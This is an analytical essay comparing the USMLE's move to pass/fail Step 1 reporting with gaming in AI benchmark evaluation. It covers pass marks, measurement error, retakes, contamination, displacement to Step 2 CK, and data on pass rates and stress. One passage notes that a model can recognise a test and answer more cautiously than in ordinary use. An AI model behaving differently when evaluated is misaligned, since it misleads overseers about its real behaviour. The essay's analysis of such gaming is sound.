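# Pass/fail reporting in the USMLE and in AI evaluation: would licensing AI systems on a threshold reduce gaming?

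## Licensing exams, AI evaluations and how each is gamed

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is the three-part examination that doctors must pass before a US state will license them. Step 1 covers the basic sciences, and students usually take it after two years of medical school. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) covers the care of patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers unsupervised general practice. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) and the Federation of State Medical Boards run the examination jointly. Examinees used to receive a three-digit score and a pass or fail for each Step. Since 26 January 2022 they have received only a pass or fail for Step 1, but they still receive scores for the other two Steps.

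AI evaluation tests artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do and how safely they do it. Most results are scores, and a company whose system scores highest can advertise that. In both medicine and AI, a good result brings rewards, which gives people a reason to raise the result in whatever way is easiest. Gaming means raising a test result without a matching rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. It doesn't have to involve cheating, and it can be unintentional.

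### Certifying and ranking

A test can certify that people meet a minimum standard, or it can rank them. Licensure needs only the first, because a licence is permission to practise that a government agency gives to anyone who meets the minimum and can later withdraw. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) traces licensure to protection of the public, who cannot easily tell a competent doctor or engineer from an incompetent one. An employer with forty applicants for five posts needs a ranking. Licensing scores are poorly suited to this because, as Margolis and colleagues point out, test designers do not build them to predict success at work or to separate applicants who have all cleared the minimum.

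A certifying test has to be precise mainly around its pass mark, the lowest passing score, whereas a ranking test has to be precise all the way up the scale because it must also distinguish strong candidates from very strong ones. People can still use one score for both purposes, as they did with the USMLE. Residency programmes, which provide supervised hospital training after medical school, have fewer places than applicants in the sought-after specialties, and they used USMLE scores to choose. USMLE (2021) said that the exam's primary purpose was licensure and that it dropped the Step 1 score because "secondary uses" were getting too much emphasis.

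### How a licensing exam sets its pass mark

The USMLE has no quota for how many candidates pass. According to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*, the pass mark represents a level of proficiency, which candidates typically reach by answering about 60% of the questions correctly. Deciding what that level should be is called standard setting.

Most licensing bodies set the pass mark using some version of the modified Angoff procedure. For each question, every member of a panel of experts estimates what proportion of minimally competent candidates, those who only just deserve to pass, would get it right. The sum of a panellist's estimates is the number of questions that such a candidate should answer correctly, and the average of these sums across the panel is the pass mark. For example, if one of two panellists estimates 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 for a four-question test (a total of 2.5) and the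 other estimates 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 (a total of 2.3), the pass mark is 2.4 out of 4, or 60%. The USMLE programme mentions only "content-based" exercises in its notices, but The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the USMLE passing score set?* (2024), a post on a blog about medical training, identifies the method as modified Angoff.

These estimates are hard to make well. Margolis and colleagues warn that panellists who qualified long ago may expect too much of a beginner, and that those who do not realise how heavily candidates prepare may expect too little. Some testing bodies therefore show the panel what share of candidates would fail at its proposed mark and let it revise that mark. Nobody can check the mark afterwards by seeing whether the people who failed make worse doctors, because those people never get a licence.

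Writing about the bar exam in *Standard Setting 101*, Kane and Kane (2018) conclude that a pass mark is a policy choice, so it should be judged by whether it achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is accurate. A mark that is too low lets incompetent lawyers practice, while one that is too high keeps capable people out of the profession and raises the fees clients pay. Evidence can narrow the range of reasonable marks, but seldom to a single point.

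A management committee drawn from medical schools, residency training, state medical boards and the public sets the USMLE's passing marks, and the physician panels only advise it. Every three or four years, the committee reviews the mark for each Step, using the findings of three separate panels, surveys of examinees, teachers and licensing officials, recent trends in performance, and the precision of the scores. USMLE's *Examination Results and Scoring* gives the current marks as 218 for Step 2 CK and 200 for Step 3, on a scale that runs to 300. The Step 1 mark was 196 when score reporting ended. The Sheriff of Sodium argues that the process has a built-in tendency to push the marks up. If so, they still don't rise at every review. In December 2024 the committee left the Step 1 mark unchanged, according to USMLE's *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1* (2024).

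### Measurement error

A candidate who sat an equivalent test, with different questions on the same subjects, would get a somewhat different score by chance. This variation is called measurement error. In its guidelines for interpreting scores, USMLE (2024) gives the standard error of measurement for Step 2 CK as about 5 points, so about two thirds of the scores a candidate might receive lie within 5 points of the candidate's true level.

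Near the pass mark, some people who should fail pass, and vice versa. If the errors are normally distributed, a candidate whose true level is 213, five points below the mark, has about a 16% chance of passing on any one attempt.

Measurement error affects ranking more than pass/fail decisions. The guidelines give a standard error of about 8 points for the difference between two candidates' scores, and they treat a difference of at least twice that, 16 points, as a likely sign of a real difference in proficiency. Among first-time candidates from US and Canadian schools between 2021 and 2024, a score of 245 was higher than 37% of scores and a score of 260 was higher than 76%. An applicant from the lower half and one from the top quarter can therefore be only 15 points apart, just under the 16-point threshold. The guidelines tell residency programmes not to select on small differences in score.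 Only 2% of the same group scored below 215 and 4% below 220, so very few scored near the pass mark.

But the scores also contain some information about how doctors later practice. Margolis and colleagues cite research from Quebec in which doctors' licensing and certification scores tracked the quality of their preventive care and disease management four to seven years later. Pass/fail reporting hides this information from readers along with the noise.

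### What an AI benchmark is

People usually compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple benchmark might consist of 500 mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the percentage that a model gets right. Universities, non-profit groups and companies build benchmarks. Independent evaluators and government institutes run tests on new models, but unlike medical students, who do not mark their own Step 2 CK, developers very often run benchmarks on their own models and report the scores in their launch announcements.

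Developers use the scores to decide which version of a model to keep working on, buyers use them to choose between products, and investors use them to guess which company is ahead. These are all ranking uses. Most benchmarks have no pass mark, and no panel has estimated what a minimally competent model would score on them. Regulators are more likely to have a certifying question, such as whether a system is safe enough to use.

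AI evaluation scores also have measurement error. If a model gets 80% of those 500 problems right, and they are a random sample of the problems it might have faced, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points. A one-point lead over a rival is therefore weak evidence that the model is better. Many models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, which adds chance variation.

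### Forms of gaming

A student controls how they prepare and what they do on exam day. With an AI system, the company controls what goes into the model, how often anyone tests it and which results the public sees, while the model controls only its answers.

Narrow preparation is the mildest form of gaming and the hardest to define. A student might drill the phrasing of practice questions and skip any part of medicine that the exam leaves out. Margolis and colleagues see no harm in a review course that teaches the subject, but they think a course in tactics for passing makes the score less informative. They make a similar distinction for medical schools that plan their teaching around the exam's published outline, since doing so may fill gaps in the curriculum or create new ones. A company prepares narrowly when it raises a model's score by training it on thousands of problems in one benchmark's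 format.

Memorised or leaked questions are a plainer case, because a student who sees the questions beforehand can score well by remembering the answers. In one investigation, USMLE found anomalous results associated with Nepal, invalidated the scores of a group of examinees and required them to sit validation exams. One examinee sued. MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that NBME argued in court that the scores reflected prior access to exam content rather than medical knowledge. The published grounds were statistical, and irregular patterns can suggest a leak without proving that any particular person used it.

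The equivalent in AI is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A company could put them there on purpose, but they can also get in by accident, since developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are posted. The standard defence is a held-out test, whose questions the developers never see and so cannot train or tune on. Licensing exams have long worked this way, but they reuse questions, which test-takers may pass on after each sitting. From 2028, the three Steps together will run on only 45 days a year, partly for security, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *USMLE to Limit Testing Dates Starting in 2028* (2026).

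Candidates can exploit measurement error by retaking an exam. The candidate with a true level of 213 had a 16% chance of passing on a single attempt. If that candidate learns nothing between attempts and the measurement errors are independent, the chance of passing at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. Margolis and colleagues confirm that retakes inflate the number of people who pass without meeting the standard. Four is also the USMLE's limit. ECFMG, the body that certifies foreign medical graduates, tells candidates that anyone who has tried a Step four times without passing may not apply again. USMLE rules also normally bar anyone who has passed a Step from retaking it, so a student can use retakes to pass but not to raise a passing score. A company faces no such limits on a benchmark it runs itself, so it can test dozens of versions of a model and keep the one that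 scores highest.

Reporting only the best run also conceals the other attempts. If a model's score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will average about 2.3 points above the model's true level, and a reader who sees only that run can't correct for it. Students have little opportunity to do this, because NBME sends Step 1 and Step 2 CK results to a student's medical school unless the student objects at least ten business days before the test, without knowing the result.

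Another form of gaming is behaving differently under test. A student may wash their hands carefully in front of an examiner but forget on the ward. A company may submit a specially tuned version of a product for testing and sell customers a different one. A model can also game a test itself, by recognising it and answering more cautiously than it does in ordinary use.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

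Campbell's law and Goodhart's law describe most of this gaming. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions on the final test. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975, in work on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the original version, which holds that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it for control.

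According to both laws, the problem comes from how people use a number. Pass/fail reporting stops them from using it to rank candidates, but they still use it to decide who passes. A candidate far above the passing mark no longer gains anything from extra points, while a candidate just below it has as much at stake as before. Residency programmes and buyers of AI systems still have to choose among everyone who passed, and they may turn to another number that people can game, so reporting less detail may only shift the gaming to that number.

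## Why the USMLE stopped reporting Step 1 scores

### How residency programmes came to rely on the score

According to USMLE's summary report on the 2019 conference that led to pass/fail reporting for Step 1, the exam's sponsors chose to report numeric scores when it began in 1992, knowing that people might use them for purposes other than licensing. The exam's designers had aimed for the greatest precision at the pass mark, and in the early 1990s medical educators and NBME staff published articles warning against treating the result as the only measure of a student's competence. In 1998, the NBME surveyed people with a stake in the results. The examinees who replied wanted to receive a number themselves but wanted their schools and residency directors to see only a pass or fail. The officials in charge of scoring policy decided that they had no basis for changing how results were reported.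 A committee that reviewed the whole programme in 2007 and 2008 also considered a change but made no recommendation, largely because so much else about the exam was changing.

Meanwhile, residency directors had more and more applications to read. The number of students entering US medical schools grew by 23% in the years after 2010, from 24,093 to 29,710, and in 2019 there were 38,376 applicants for 32,194 first-year residency posts. There were enough posts overall for US students, since seniors at the country's MD-granting schools and candidates from osteopathic schools (which award a DO) together numbered about 25,000, but they still applied widely. The average applicant applied to 78 programmes in 2014 and 90 in 2018, although guidance from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) typically put the best number between 15 and 55.

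The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which pairs applicants with posts, surveys programme directors about how they choose applicants. NRMP (2018) found that the average programme received 904 applications for 7 posts, rejected 48% of them through a standardised screening process and invited 121 people to interview. In choosing whom to interview, 94% of programmes considered the score on Step 1 or its osteopathic equivalent, more than considered any other factor, and 64% required a target score on Step 1 rather than just a pass. The score counted for less when directors ranked the people they had interviewed, with 78% considering it and 96% considering how the applicant had got on with the faculty.

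Only 29% of directors replied to that survey, and it is unclear how fast their reliance on the score had grown. Student Doctor Network (2011) reported an earlier survey in which 73% of directors considered licensing scores important in choosing interviewees, but the two questions may have differed. NRMP (2020) found slightly lower figures than in 2018, with 90% of programmes considering Step 1 and 55% setting a target. The response rate had fallen to 18%, and the directors replied a few weeks after the USMLE announced that it would stop reporting the score.

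Residency directors had few other ways to compare students from different schools. Many medical schools had replaced grades with pass/fail or other broad categories, partly because of concerns about students' well-being and bias in grading. Schools that still gave grades could be generous with them. In ENTtoday (2019), Dr Schaitkin, a residency director in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery), described a school that gave honours to 60% of students for their surgery rotation and a high pass to the other 40%. Step 1 scores therefore mattered partly because schools' earlier move to pass/fail reporting had removed grades that directors might have used instead.

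### Measurement error and rising scores

Programmes that filtered applicants by score took little account of measurement error. J. Bryan Carmody, a physician at Eastern Virginia Medical School who writes The Sheriff of Sodium, explained on The Health Care Blog that the standard error of measurement was 6 points, so a score of 240 was compatible with a true level from 228 to 252. Suppose a programme interviewed only applicants who scored 240 or more. If the errors were normally distributed, an applicant whose true level was 235 had about a 20% chance of getting through the filter, and one whose true level was 245 had about the same chance of being excluded.

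The average score among US students also rose, from roughly 200 in the early 1990s to roughly 230 by the late 2010s. The USMLE's management committee had raised the pass mark six times by 2019, according to The Sheriff of Sodium's *Raising the bar* (2019). Carmody doubts that students had become smarter. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *A peek inside the USMLE sausage factory* (2019), he attributes the rise to pressure to compete for residencies. Even if he is right, not all of the rise was gaming, because a student who spends an extra two months on physiology and pharmacology presumably learns some of both. We can't tell from the averages alone how many of the extra points came from that learning and how many from practice at the test.

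### The parallel curriculum

Many students followed what educators call a parallel curriculum, studying for Step 1 alongside their school's own teaching. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* lists its staples, including the review book First Aid, the question bank UWorld and the flashcard program Anki, and describes their use as nearly universal. In *The United States Medical Licensing Examination Step 1 Is Changing*, Liu (2020) wrote as a medical student that most of the classmates who skipped lectures were studying with such products, which they thought more efficient. In focus groups with 23 students at one medical college, *One test to rule them all* found that students came to believe the licensing exams mattered more than anything else in medical school.

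Schools also adapted their teaching to the exam. *Exploring the usage of learning resources by medical students* describes how educators at the University of North Carolina compared their basic-science course with "high-yield" Step 1 topics in 2016, using First Aid as a guide. They also trained students in test-taking and gave them subscriptions to commercial question banks. The University of Queensland went further. In 2017 it mapped all of its preclinical course objectives to those of Step 1, according to *Ten Years of a Trans-Pacific Medical Education Partnership*. Australian medical courses have no licensing exam, but one group of Queensland's students does its clinical training with Ochsner, a hospital system in Louisiana. Some of this work probably filled real gaps in the teaching, but it was also expensive. The Sheriff of Sodium's *#USMLEPassFail* gives $495,000 as the annual cost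 of preparing for Step 1 at one prominent US school.

Some of the money that people spent on preparation went to the NBME. *On Step 1 Mania, USMLE Score Reporting, and Financial Conflict of Interest* (Carmody and Rajasekaran, 2020) traces much of the growth in the NBME's revenue over two decades to products and services that nobody needs for a licence. It argues that the NBME, a non-profit, had a conflict of interest in deciding how to report results, because these sales depended on "Step 1 mania" and would probably fall if the exam became pass/fail. Carmody had already claimed in *The new USMLE score report* (The Sheriff of Sodium, 2019) that the NBME profited more from self-assessment exams and related services than from the USMLE. A conflict of interest doesn't make the score a bad measure, and the NBME eventually agreed to drop the Step 1 score. But it kept the score for Step 2 CK, which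 left students with a reason to keep buying practice exams.

### Arguments over the score

According to Murphy's *USMLE Step 1 score switch*, the American Medical Association (AMA) objected that the score harmed students' well-being and distracted them from skills such as teamwork and communication. Chen and colleagues gave the students' view in a 2019 article on the "Step 1 climate" in the preclinical years. In a 2016 article, Prober and colleagues had criticised filtering applications by score and urged residency programmes to rethink how they used Step 1. They thought many other factors were likely to predict performance in residency at least as well. They still wanted programme directors to have comparable information, so they called for nationally comparable measures of the skills that Step 1 leaves out.

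Defenders replied that no such measures existed yet, and that the score let directors compare students from schools with very different curricula. This mattered most to applicants whose schools meant little to US directors. Graduates of foreign schools make up about a quarter of US physicians, and ECFMG considers an effective assessment essential for them to compete for residency posts. Osteopathic students have their own licensing exam, but only 56% of programmes in the 2020 NRMP survey considered scores on its first level, so a good Step 1 score could help them too.

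Carmody argued the reverse in The Sheriff of Sodium's *USMLE Step 1* (2019), suggesting that the score might be a key reason foreign graduates were less likely to get a post. He and the score's defenders may have had different graduates in mind. A foreign graduate who scored 250 could use the result to overcome a director's doubts about an unfamiliar school, whereas one who scored 215 would be screened out at the start. Because the number of posts stays the same, the score affects only who gets them.

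A similar dispute concerned race. Students from under-represented minorities score lower on average, and participants at the 2019 conference said that the use of scores had reduced diversity. Carmody complained that NBME executives regarded Step 1 as a cure for bias, presumably because the marking ignores who the candidate is.

The best evidence for reporting Step 1 scores was that they predict later exam results. Residents take a board exam to become certified in a specialty, and the body that accredits residency programmes tracks how many pass, so programme directors have a reason to avoid applicants who are likely to fail. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* cites correlations between Step 1 scores and board results in several fields, and notes that low scores in particular are associated with failure. Carmody's *The Mythology of USMLE Step 1 Scores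 and Board Certification* (The Sheriff of Sodium, 2019) discusses a study in which residents who had failed Step 1 were twice as likely to fail the internal medicine boards, while 99% of those who had scored above 211 passed. Among surgical residents with scores above 200, 85.7% passed their boards at the first attempt.

If nearly everyone who scores above 211 on Step 1 passes the internal medicine boards, a director in that specialty barely improves the odds of a resident passing them by preferring a 250 to a 230. Knowing only whether an applicant scored above 211 would be nearly as useful for predicting this as knowing the exact score. But the Step 1 pass mark is 196, so a director learns less from a pass than from knowing that an applicant scored above 211.

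Predicting another exam is also different from predicting how well someone treats patients. The American Medical Student Association (AMSA, 2019) said nobody had shown any correlation between Step scores and the quality of a doctor's practice. The Quebec research on licensing scores and preventive care suggests this claim would be too strong if applied to licensing exams in general, though that research did not cover Step 1. The NBME's leaders had asked for more evidence before making any change. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Checking the references* (2019), Carmody objected that nobody could study the effects of a pass/fail Step 1 until one existed, and that the case for using the scores to select residents also lacked good evidence.

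### The 2019 conference

The debate gained momentum in April 2018 at an AMA meeting of medical schools. Afterwards, the heads of the NBME, the Federation of State Medical Boards, the AMA, the AAMC and ECFMG agreed to sponsor the Invitational Conference on USMLE Scoring (InCUS). The five organisations held it at the NBME's headquarters in Philadelphia on 11 and 12 March 2019, with about 45 guests and 20 of their own staff. The guests included medical school and residency teachers, members of state medical boards, students and residents from US and foreign schools, and members of the public. The organisers had also asked more than 200 organisations for comments. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *Stonewalled* (2019), Carmody complained that the NBME was helping to run a conference on a question in which it had a financial stake.

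According to the summary report, participants spent much of their discussion on pass/fail reporting, either for Step 1 alone or for the whole USMLE. They also discussed score bands, such as quarters or fifths of the candidates. Bands would have hidden small differences between most applicants but exaggerated those between people just either side of a boundary, and measurement error would often have decided who fell on which side. Another option was a composite score for Step 1, Step 2 CK and Step 2 Clinical Skills, a practical exam with people trained to play patients. A composite score would have made any one exam less decisive but still given programmes a number to rank applicants by.

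Some less prominent suggestions addressed particular complaints more directly. One was to report only whether a candidate scored above or below a cut-off chosen to identify those at risk of failing their boards, which would have suited the evidence on board results well. Another was to limit the number of residency applications per person, which would have left program directors with fewer applications to sort by score.

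The report did not list keeping the score unchanged among its main options, though some participants thought the problem was how programmes used the score rather than the score itself. Many attendees acknowledged that the score might have caused no controversy if programmes had given it a weight of 10%, or even 25%, when selecting applicants. A programme that rejects everyone below a cut-off gives the score a weight of 100% at that stage. The exam's owners could not control how programmes weighted the score and could only decide whether to report it.

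The preliminary recommendations, published in June 2019, were cautious. The USMLE programme was to reduce the emphasis on scores in residency selection by considering "changes such as pass/fail scoring", speed up research on whether scores predict performance in residency and practice, and minimise racial differences in results. A panel from several organisations was to work on the wider transition from medical school to residency, because removing the scores alone might create new problems for applicants and programmes. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *InCUS* (2019), Carmody called the report the biggest non-event of his lifetime. The sponsors took public comments until 26 July.

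### The decision of February 2020

On 12 February 2020, the NBME and the Federation of State Medical Boards announced that Step 1 would become pass/fail. USMLE (2020) attributed the change to the unintended consequences of using the scores to screen residency applicants and to concerns about students' well-being and education. State medical boards could keep using the exam as before.

The owners also cut the number of attempts allowed at each Step from six to four. In USMLE's podcast on the decision, David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards explained that a lower limit would expose less of the exam's content, and that people who needed many attempts rarely went on to finish the exams, apply successfully for residency and obtain a licence. The lower limit also reduces the role of luck. If a candidate five points below the pass mark had a 50% chance of passing at least once in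 four tries, six tries would raise that chance to about 65%.

Another new rule would have required candidates to pass Step 1 before taking Step 2 Clinical Skills, so that nobody would see the exam's cases without first showing some basic knowledge. Most candidates already took the exams in that order. The rule was due to start no earlier than March 2021, but the USMLE programme discontinued the Clinical Skills exam that January.

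Step 2 CK and Step 3 kept their three-digit scores. Asked on the podcast whether the concerns about Step 1 would shift to Step 2 CK, Johnson said the owners had assumed that programmes wanting a standardised number would probably turn to that exam. They expected displacement, in which pressure and gaming move to another measure when the first is no longer useful for ranking. They were willing to accept this because Step 2 CK tests clinical knowledge and, in Johnson's reading of the research, predicts some aspects of a doctor's performance better than Step 1 does.

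The USMLE's owners also wanted to give residency programmes time to find better ways of choosing applicants. After the pandemic began, some students asked the owners to bring the change forward and others asked them to delay it. In June 2020, USMLE decided to keep its original timetable, partly because many people feared that a hurried change would make programme directors rely more on the reputation of an applicant's medical school. USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021) set the start date as 26 January 2022.

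### What candidates and programmes see now

The USMLE programme still calculates a Step 1 score for every candidate and compares it with the pass mark, but the report for candidates who pass shows only the word "Pass". They get no feedback on individual subjects either, as USMLE (2021) stated before the change.

Candidates who fail receive much more detail. According to USMLE, their report includes a chart showing how far they scored below the pass mark. It also rates their performance in each content area as lower than, about the same as, or higher than that of people who only just passed. The report is meant to help them plan their study for another attempt.

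Medical schools receive USMLE reports on their students as a group. NBME's *Commonly Asked Questions Enhanced USMLE School Score Reports* (2022) describes a plot of the distribution of students' scores, with the pass mark and median shown. The plot gives the distribution's approximate shape instead of the exact proportion at each score, which helps keep schools from reading too much into measurement error or ordinary variation between year groups.

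USMLE transcripts show only "Pass" or "Fail" for Step 1 exams taken on or after 26 January 2022. Earlier results still appear with three-digit scores, so for several rounds of applications, residency programme directors would have a Step 1 score for some applicants and only a pass for others.

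## What happened after Step 1 became pass/fail

### Pass rates

More students failed Step 1 after it stopped reporting scores. USMLE's *Performance Data* lists pass rates separately for first-time takers and for all takers, including repeaters. Published papers sometimes mix the two. *Assessing the Impact of USMLE Step 1 Going Pass-Fail* (English, 2024) compares the pass rate for all US MD takers, which was 95% in 2021 and 91% in 2022, with a first-time rate for graduates of foreign schools. The table uses first-time rates throughout because they are a better guide to how well students prepare, since they don't depend on how many people failed the year before.

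| Year | US MD schools | US DO schools | Foreign schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97% | 96% | 82% |
| 2020 | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| 2021 | 96% | 94% | 82% |
| 2022 | 93% | 89% | 74% |
| 2023 | 92% | 87% | 72% |
| 2024 | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| 2025 | 93% | 89% | 75% |

The figures count Canadian students with the US groups through 2024 and with the foreign group in 2025. The year 2020 is a poor baseline because the pandemic disrupted testing and fewer people took the exam. The pass rate for US MD students was 96% or 97% each year from 2016 to 2019, so it fell five or six percentage points to its low in 2024.

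The small change in the pass rate meant many more failures. Roughly 600 US MD students failed their first attempt in 2019, compared with about 2,100 in 2024 and about 1,600 in 2025. Repeat attempts by US MD students rose from 838 in 2019 to 2,422 in 2024.

### Why more students failed

The pass mark rose from 194 to 196 on the day that score reporting ended, and USMLE warned that this accounted for some of the extra failures in 2022. If US MD students' scores in 2021 were normally distributed around 230, the average of the late 2010s, and 4% were below 194, then about 4.9% would have been below 196. On that rough estimate, the higher mark explains around one point of the three-point fall in the pass rate in 2022. It explains none of the further fall by 2024, because the mark stayed at 196. English points out that pass rates went up slightly when the mark rose from 192 to 194 in 2018.

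Some students also changed when they took the exam. Those who feared a low score had a reason to wait until after 26 January 2022, and those who expected a high one had a reason to test earlier. USMLE noticed shifts in timing around that date and cautioned that the people who tested then may not have been typical. If weaker students moved from late 2021 into 2022, the pass rate would look better than it should in 2021 and worse in 2022. This effect should have faded by 2023, but the rate for US MD students kept falling for two more years.

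The mix of candidates changed too. The number of first-time candidates from foreign schools rose by 30%, from 16,952 in 2021 to 22,030 in 2022, and has stayed above 22,000 since. Some of them may have been unwilling to take the exam when a low score would have gone on their record. The pass rate for all takers fell from 88% to 82%. The larger share of foreign candidates would have lowered it by about one point if each group had kept its 2021 pass rate. Changes in who chose to take the exam may also have lowered the pass rate within the foreign group. They are a less likely explanation for US MD students, most of whom have to pass Step 1 to progress.

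The pandemic is harder to rule out. Students who took Step 1 in the spring of 2022 had typically started medical school in the autumn of 2020, and English thinks the disruption to teaching probably affected their results significantly. Those who took it in 2024 had mostly started in 2022, after the worst of the disruption, yet they did slightly worse than the 2022 group. The pandemic could still have affected them through their college courses. The partial recovery in 2025 could equally reflect a fading pandemic effect or schools and students learning how much preparation a pass/fail exam requires.

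Step 2 CK offers a comparison because the same cohorts went on to take it and it kept its numeric score. First-time pass rates for US MD students were 99% in the two years to June 2022 and 98% in each of the three years after that. If the pandemic had left these students with large gaps in their knowledge, the rate might have fallen further. This is weak evidence, though, because so few US students score near the pass mark that their average could drop a good deal before the pass rate moved.

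USMLE did not change the content specifications or target difficulty of the Step 1 questions in 2022, which leaves reduced effort as the explanation for the higher failure rate. Reduced effort would raise the rate even if students judged their own level well. With a standard error of measurement of 6 points, a student whose true level is 215 has less than a 0.1% chance of scoring below the passing score of 196, while a student whose true level is 205 has about a 7% chance. When a score of 240 helped students win a residency post, those who aimed for it and fell short usually still passed. Once students could aim only to pass, more of them ended up close enough to the passing score to fail through bad luck.

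As with the earlier rise in scores, the pass rate can't show how much of the lost effort had gone into learning and how much into test practice. It also shows very little about students well above the passing mark, whose knowledge could have risen or fallen without changing how many passed.

### How much students studied

The most direct evidence on effort comes from Nova Southeastern University in Florida. *Comparison of Medical students' preparation for the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Prasad, Perez and Carnevale, 2025) compared four consecutive classes there, about 200 students in all. Two classes took the scored exam, in 2020 and 2021, and two took the pass/fail exam, in 2022 and 2023. The classes had similar college grades and admission-test scores. Every student took the same kind of compulsory course, which was independent study for Step 1 with a school-approved study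 plan. At the end, at least 94% of each class reported how long they had worked.

Students in the pass/fail classes reported studying for fewer weeks and fewer hours a day. Most of them reported six to ten hours a day, while days of more than ten to twelve hours were more common in the scored classes. Average practice exam results still did not differ significantly between the classes. Results varied more in the pass/fail classes, and their lowest scores were typically five to ten percentage points below the lowest in the scored classes.

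These results fit the idea that the scored exam led students to do a lot of extra work for little gain on the practice exams, and that some of the weakest students did too little under pass/fail. But each class had only about 50 students, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in averages, and one struggling student can determine a class's lowest score. The NBME also changed how it reported some of the practice results for the last class, so Prasad and colleagues could not compare those results directly with earlier years.

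First-time pass rates at Nova Southeastern were 100% and 98% for the scored classes, then 98% and 96% for the pass/fail ones. Given the class sizes, that is roughly none, one, one and two failures. The national rate fell by more over the same period. The school's approved study plans and compulsory practice exams may have protected its students, in which case its results understate the decline elsewhere.

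The students also changed their study resources. UWorld stayed at about 26% of the resources they listed, while the review products Pathoma and Boards and Beyond together fell from about 32% to 18%. Anki flashcards doubled to 11%, and NBME practice exams rose from 1.3% to 5.8%. The rise in practice exams is what one would expect from students who only needed to pass, since a practice exam is a good way to check whether they are safely above the pass mark. There is no sign in these figures that the parallel curriculum went away.

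Two other differences between the classes could explain some of the drop in study time. The scored classes prepared at the height of the pandemic, when students had fewer other things to do. The first scored class was also the medical school's first class, and its students may have worked harder because nobody had gone before them. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who studied less were the ones who did worse.

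*Strategies for Success* (Derby, Olson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed two classes at the University of South Dakota that had taken the pass/fail exam, asking what had discouraged them from studying for it. Of 125 students, 67 replied and 57 answered this question. Only eight (14%) said the move to pass/fail had harmed their motivation very much or extremely. Forty-seven said that trying to understand the school's own course material had harmed it at least moderately, and the same number said this of trying to get good grades. The thresholds differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and students may not want to admit that they tried less hard. Still, the answers suggest that coursework now competes with Step 1 for students' time, whereas students used to put Step 1 first.

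Many of the same students still wanted their teaching to follow the exam more closely. They no longer received a score, but they still had to pass. Of the 37 who commented on the curriculum, 19 asked for more NBME-style questions in the school's weekly quizzes or for content closer to what Step 1 tests. Derby and colleagues recommend that schools introduce this kind of practice earlier.

Schools are also giving basic science less time. Derby and colleagues cite figures showing that 62% of US medical schools expect to shorten the stage before clinical training from two years to a year and a half, but only 21% of those schools say the pass/fail exam influenced the decision.

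### Stress

One reason for the change was to relieve pressure on students. The best evidence on whether it worked is a 2023 study by Baniadam and colleagues, which compared two adjacent classes at Georgetown University. Students in the pass/fail class reported less stress about Step 1 than students in the scored class during the early and middle parts of their second year, but the difference disappeared in the weeks they set aside to study for the exam. According to the summary of the study in *Impact of USMLE Step 1 transition to pass/fail scoring system* (Al Doori, Zaki and Joshi, 2024), the pass/fail students were more stressed about Step 2, their preclinical grades and their clinical rotations, and the two classes' overall stress was similar.

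This suggests a real but limited benefit. Several months of second year became easier, when students are supposed to be learning from their courses, but some of the worry moved to later exams. The comparison includes only one class before the change and one after, so differences in teaching or pandemic restrictions could explain some of the improvement.

Al Doori and colleagues surveyed 102 third-year students at Drexel University who had taken the pass/fail exam, 97% of whom had passed. In the month before the exam, 35% had moderate to high anxiety. Only 68 answered the questions on sleep, and about 74% of them had slept poorly that month. About two thirds of students felt that they put more into their education than was reasonable for their health. But the survey had no group that took the scored exam, so we can't tell whether strain rose or fell after the change. It also relied on students'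 memories of how they had felt.

The free comments in the South Dakota survey are similar. Of 28 students who wrote about mental health, 13 described struggling with it, and three called it the worst of their time in medical school or of their lives. Struggling students may be more likely to comment, so these numbers don't give the rate for the whole class.

The last weeks stayed stressful because the consequences of failing are at least as bad as before. A failed attempt remains on a student's transcript, and Al Doori and colleagues cite a survey of 1,200 residency directors in which a third said they would never consider someone who had failed Step 1 at the first attempt. Students who are confident of passing have mostly stopped worrying about the difference between 235 and 245, but a fail is now the only Step 1 result that sets one applicant apart from another.

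### Displacement to Step 2 CK

Residency directors still had to choose among their applicants. In surveys conducted before the change and published in 2021 and 2022, directors in general surgery, plastic surgery and otolaryngology expected to rely more on Step 2 CK scores, clinical rotation grades and written evaluations. Khorsand Askari, Wunderly and Shabpiray (2026), in *Pass/Fail Grading and United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) Step 1 Reform*, reviewed this research and concluded that the change appears to have moved the emphasis to those measures. The surveys recorded only intentions, and all three covered surgical fields, where competition for posts is strong. Directors in specialties with enough posts for everyone may have changed much less.

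Lenze and colleagues (2024) used a survey of people who applied for US residencies in 2023, some of whom had a numeric Step 1 score while others had only a pass. Applicants with a numeric score received more interview offers. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between applicants, the type of report made no difference to whether they matched to a post.

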